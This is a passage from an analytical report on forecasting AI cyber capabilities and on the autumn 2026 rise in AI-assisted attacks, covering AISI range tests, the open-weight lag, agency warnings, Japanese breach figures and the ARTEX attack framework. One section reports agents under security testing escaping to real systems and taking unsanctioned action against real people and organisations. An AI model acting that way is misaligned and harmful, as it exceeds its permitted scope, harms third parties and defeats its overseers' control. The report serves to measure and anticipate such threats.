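AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the range the first time AISI tested them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the rest of the post: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI misjudged the gap between the models and the range even though it had better information than almost any other forecaster. It had tested the leading models for years, designed the range itself, and had help from a security company and a government agency.

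Some of the error came from the time it took to build the range. At AISI's February rate, the time horizon of the best models roughly doubles in five months, and at twice that pace it roughly quadruples. To last for a year after it opens, a range would have to be about 12 times as hard as anything the best model could manage when work began, or about 150 times at the faster pace. AISI has revised its forecasts upwards repeatedly this year, according to Thesis9, so its designers were probably working from too low a rate.

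The target may also have been weaker than its builders thought. The NCSC reviewed the design, but somebody made a mistake when setting up the network. The runs can't show how long Zero Energy would have resisted attack without that mistake. But real networks contain such mistakes too, often made years ago by people who have since left, so estimates of the effort an attack requires will usually be too high if they are based on the network's design.

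De Zoete's remark is too vague to show how large the error was, because "a lot longer" could mean six months or three years. AISI could learn more from its next range by recording, before the first test, the probability that each model will solve it by a given date. A company has a harder time estimating its own security, because it rarely has a complete record of what is on its network and can't let an AI attack the whole network 12 times as a test.

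## The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Tests on simulated networks measure what a model can break when someone uses it to attack a target, but they can't show how many people will do so or how much damage would follow. The second half of 2026 offers a first check, because two public statements from that summer imply roughly when trouble would come, and attacks did rise in the autumn.

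### Two statements from the summer

In June 2026, the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned about AI. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* reported that the agencies expected the best models to defeat current security practices. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The forecast is hard to grade because "months" could mean three or eleven.

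In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (released in June) did about as well as Opus 4.6 (February). On cyber ranges, it did about as well as Opus 4.5 (the previous November). AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

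That is in line with Lyptus's 5.7 months and with AISI's earlier estimate of four to eight months, which used outside data and covered abilities in general. But the lag can be longer on long attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks five months after Opus 4.5 came out, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not a leading model at the time.

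### From a lag to a date

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI found that the safeguards on the open-weight models it tested hardly got in the way. The lag therefore gives a rough date for wider access:

date of wide access = release of the closed model + lag

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models that did far better than AISI's trend, both appeared in April 2026. Adding a lag of 4 to 7 months gives a window of August to November 2026. The older lag of 6 to 10 months would give October 2026 to February 2027.

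This assumes that open-weight models make the same jump as the closed ones, which is uncertain. If they instead stay 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, the leads that Epoch AI measured imply they would match GPT-5.5 between November 2026 and February 2027, and Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. In that case, few attackers would have had an open-weight model as capable as April's closed models when the autumn attacks began.

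GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time of AISI's tests, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. A stronger open-weight model may have been available by autumn, since AISI expected the weights of Kimi K3 to be released at the end of July.

### What the agencies reported

At first, there was little sign of a rise in attacks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, British officials were forecasting an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had still not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws being found.

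Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, summarises the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The two November statements may refer to different things. For example, one may refer to the use of newly found flaws and the other to incidents of all kinds. Agencies also learn of many break-ins weeks after they happen. Either way, a forecaster who had checked in October might have wrongly concluded that the warning had failed.

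The NCSC attributed the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect an AI model to hacking tools and let it carry out several stages of an attack. Their makers originally intended them for security testing. The US cybersecurity agency CISA described the same thing in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), and reported "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

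On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) dated the campaigns to "at least October 2026". Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a presidential order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term in the FBI's title doesn't indicate how capable the AI was. Skinner also notes that officials attributed most of November's large technology outages to technical faults, so those outages don't belong in a count of attacks.

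These statements agree on the direction of the change, but none of them says how large it was.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan has published the best numbers. Businesses there must tell the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, when personal data leaks or may have leaked. The table uses the monthly counts for unauthorised access from the commission's summary of recent trends in such leaks, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*.

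| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | More than 100,000 people affected | Number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 45 | 197 |

Reports grew by 11% to 29% a month from May to September, then the daily rate rose fivefold in October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the whole previous fiscal year, or about 3.4 a day, which is a fifteenth of October's rate.

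Some of this increase could come from a change in reporting. Companies that read about other breaches may check their own systems and report anything suspicious, which would fit the rise in the share of reports with an unknown number of victims, from 3% in April to 24% in October. But the number of reports per day of leaks affecting more than 100,000 people also rose about fivefold between September and October. Companies are less likely to overlook leaks of that size, even when few other breaches are in the news, so more diligent reporting probably explains only part of the increase.

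Double counting is a bigger problem. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same break-in. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one supplier, Plaid, that caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. At September's rate, the first 16 days of October would have brought about 160 reports. The actual count was about 670 higher, and one break-in on Plaid's scale could produce that many extra reports by itself.

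The same article cites a private survey that counted 237 breaches in November, 52 of them at cloud suppliers. Breaches at cloud suppliers had stayed below 10 a month until the summer. The survey's total is far below the regulator's October figure, so the two sources must be counting different things and can't be combined into one series. But the survey suggests that attacks on suppliers were still a serious problem in November.

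The regulator's table also doesn't record whether the attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese figures, links many, but not all, of the attacks to AI tools.

Companies that help victims recover reported a much smaller increase, telling Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, according to Greig. That figure is also flawed, because a company that is full can't take more cases. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that the Israeli company Sygnia reached capacity on 29 October and began turning victims away. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) found that not all security companies were struggling.

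Attacks could therefore have increased from under twofold to about fifteenfold over the previous year, depending on the country and the measure. The rise itself is well established, but its size is less certain than most of the AI measurements earlier in this report.

### Tests that reached real systems

Other evidence comes from accidents. Martin reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

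One objection to tests on simulated networks is that a model may succeed only because the designers left a route for it to find. Nobody prepared the real systems in these cases for the models, so the incidents are good evidence that some hacking ability carries over from tests to the outside world.

The AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 are weak evidence of how often AI models succeed in breaking into real systems, because nobody has published the number of systems that models tried and failed to enter. Basic methods also work mainly on weakly protected targets.

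### Did better models cause the rise?

The timing fits the lag, since the NCSC's rise began in September and Japan's jump came in October, both inside the August to November window. But that window covers four months, so a surge starting in a random month would have a one in three chance of falling inside it.

The kind of attack fits less well with the idea that attackers had suddenly gained the abilities of Mythos Preview, since they should then have been using new flaws and breaking into well-protected networks. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new and that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. CISA likewise said that AI hacking frameworks had not changed attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts about familiar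 attacks that now move faster. These agencies may share information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers.

In at least one possible exception, Chinese hackers allegedly used one of the frameworks to discover a zero-day while breaking into Asian universities, according to an Amazon report cited by Greig. A few such cases could easily go unnoticed among thousands of simpler attacks.

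A free tool better explains why the rise was sudden. ARTEX, the framework that the agencies mention most, was released as open-source software in July, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that ARTEX's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, came down on 8 October. People already had copies by then. By 24 November, 8,427 ARTEX control panels had been seen on the internet, 90% of them for the first time after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

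Anthropic had expected something like this. It had analyzed malicious users and found that carrying out a whole attack no longer required the most skilled people. It predicted that dangerous users would increasingly differ from others in the software they used around a model. AISI's lag compares models, so it doesn't measure the quality of that software.

Prices also fell. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 80 such tasks with the older model and about 3,600 with the newer one. The number of attacks could therefore grow greatly even if every attack was already possible in November 2025.

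The NCSC mentioned both cheap open-weight models and "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised use of closed models. A criminal who buys access to GPT-5.5 from a reseller doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. If resold access had been the main cause, though, the rise could have started in spring. The agencies have not published how many attacks used each kind of model.

None of these explanations is fully separate from better AI. ARTEX would have been of little use with the models of 2023, and a large fall in the price of a given ability is itself a form of progress. AI had also carried out at least one real attack before the window opened. In July, the security company Sysdig described what it considered the first documented ransomware operation run by an AI agent, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) recounts. (Ransomware locks a victim's files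 until the victim pays.)

Most plausibly, models had become good enough for routine attacks by early 2026, and a free tool and low prices then gave this ability to many more people. The April jump may have played only a small part. Investigators could test this by publishing which models the attackers used. If most were no better than Opus 4.6, the attacks would be evidence of what frontier models could do in February, not April.

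On this account, the Five Eyes agencies were right that attacks would change within months, but good security practice was not yet obsolete. The NCSC had described the harm more accurately in an older assessment of the threat up to 2027, which predicted that AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. The NCSC also expected the most significant development to be AI that finds flaws and builds exploits. This ability was visible in tests in 2026 but barely in the autumn attacks.

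### From ability to damage

Forecasting damage takes several quantities that no capability test measures. A simple version is

breaches per month = attackers × targets each one tries × share of attempts that succeed

damage per month = breaches × average loss per breach

Greater ability mostly raises the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers each try 10 organisations a month and succeed 2% of the time, causing 200 breaches a month. A better model that doubles the success rate raises this to 400. A tool that lets each attacker try 100 organisations, with the same success rate, raises it to 2,000. CISA describes more organisations being targeted with the same techniques, which resembles the second case.

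The table lists what has to be added to a capability forecast and what is known about each item for autumn 2026.

| Item | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months; 8,427 visible ARTEX panels | How much resold access attackers bought |
| Motive | Expert judgement | Any measurement |
| Number of attackers | Reports of criminal and state users | A count |
| Exposed targets | Breach reports, which cover targets already hit | How many easy targets remain |
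| Response | Workload of recovery companies; a few timed cases | How often defenders stop an attack |

Researchers have the best data on access, and the lag is the only item they have measured more than once. Motive may matter less for a short forecast, because it probably changes slowly. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals. Falling costs can still make less valuable targets worth attacking.

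The number of attackers is probably the most important unknown. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once, while the NCSC says the AI agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Both can be true if beginners can now do what professionals did before. More people would then be able to attack, though the best attackers would be no more dangerous. State groups are also using the tools, and Greig reports that Microsoft has seen prominent Chinese ones do so.

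How long a surge lasts depends on the supply of exposed targets. The NCSC points out that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. When many attackers first search this way, they therefore find weaknesses that have built up over a long time. Suppose 10,000 organisations have such a weakness, another 200 acquire one each month, attackers find a fifth of the remainder every month, and each victim then fixes the problem. Breaches would start at 2,000 a month and fall to about 320 a month a year later, even if the AI remained just as capable.

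Forecasters would then be badly wrong to extend October's growth, or to take the later fall as a sign that AI had stopped improving. Better models could also refill the stock, as happened with Firefox, and slow patching would keep it from shrinking. Japan's November survey shows no decline in attacks on suppliers, but it covers only one month after the jump.

Defenders' response affects both the success rate of attacks and the loss per breach. Canadian officials dealt with cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping an intruder in each hour, as in the Zero Energy example, they would stop a three-hour attack only 14% of the time. The real chance may be higher, because the NCSC says the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may not be.

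The News International reports that even ransomware gangs were overloaded in October. A gang still needs people to pick out valuable data and negotiate with victims, so one that can handle five victims a month won't collect ten times the ransoms from fifty break-ins. Breaches can therefore grow much faster than the damage, at least until criminals automate that work as well.
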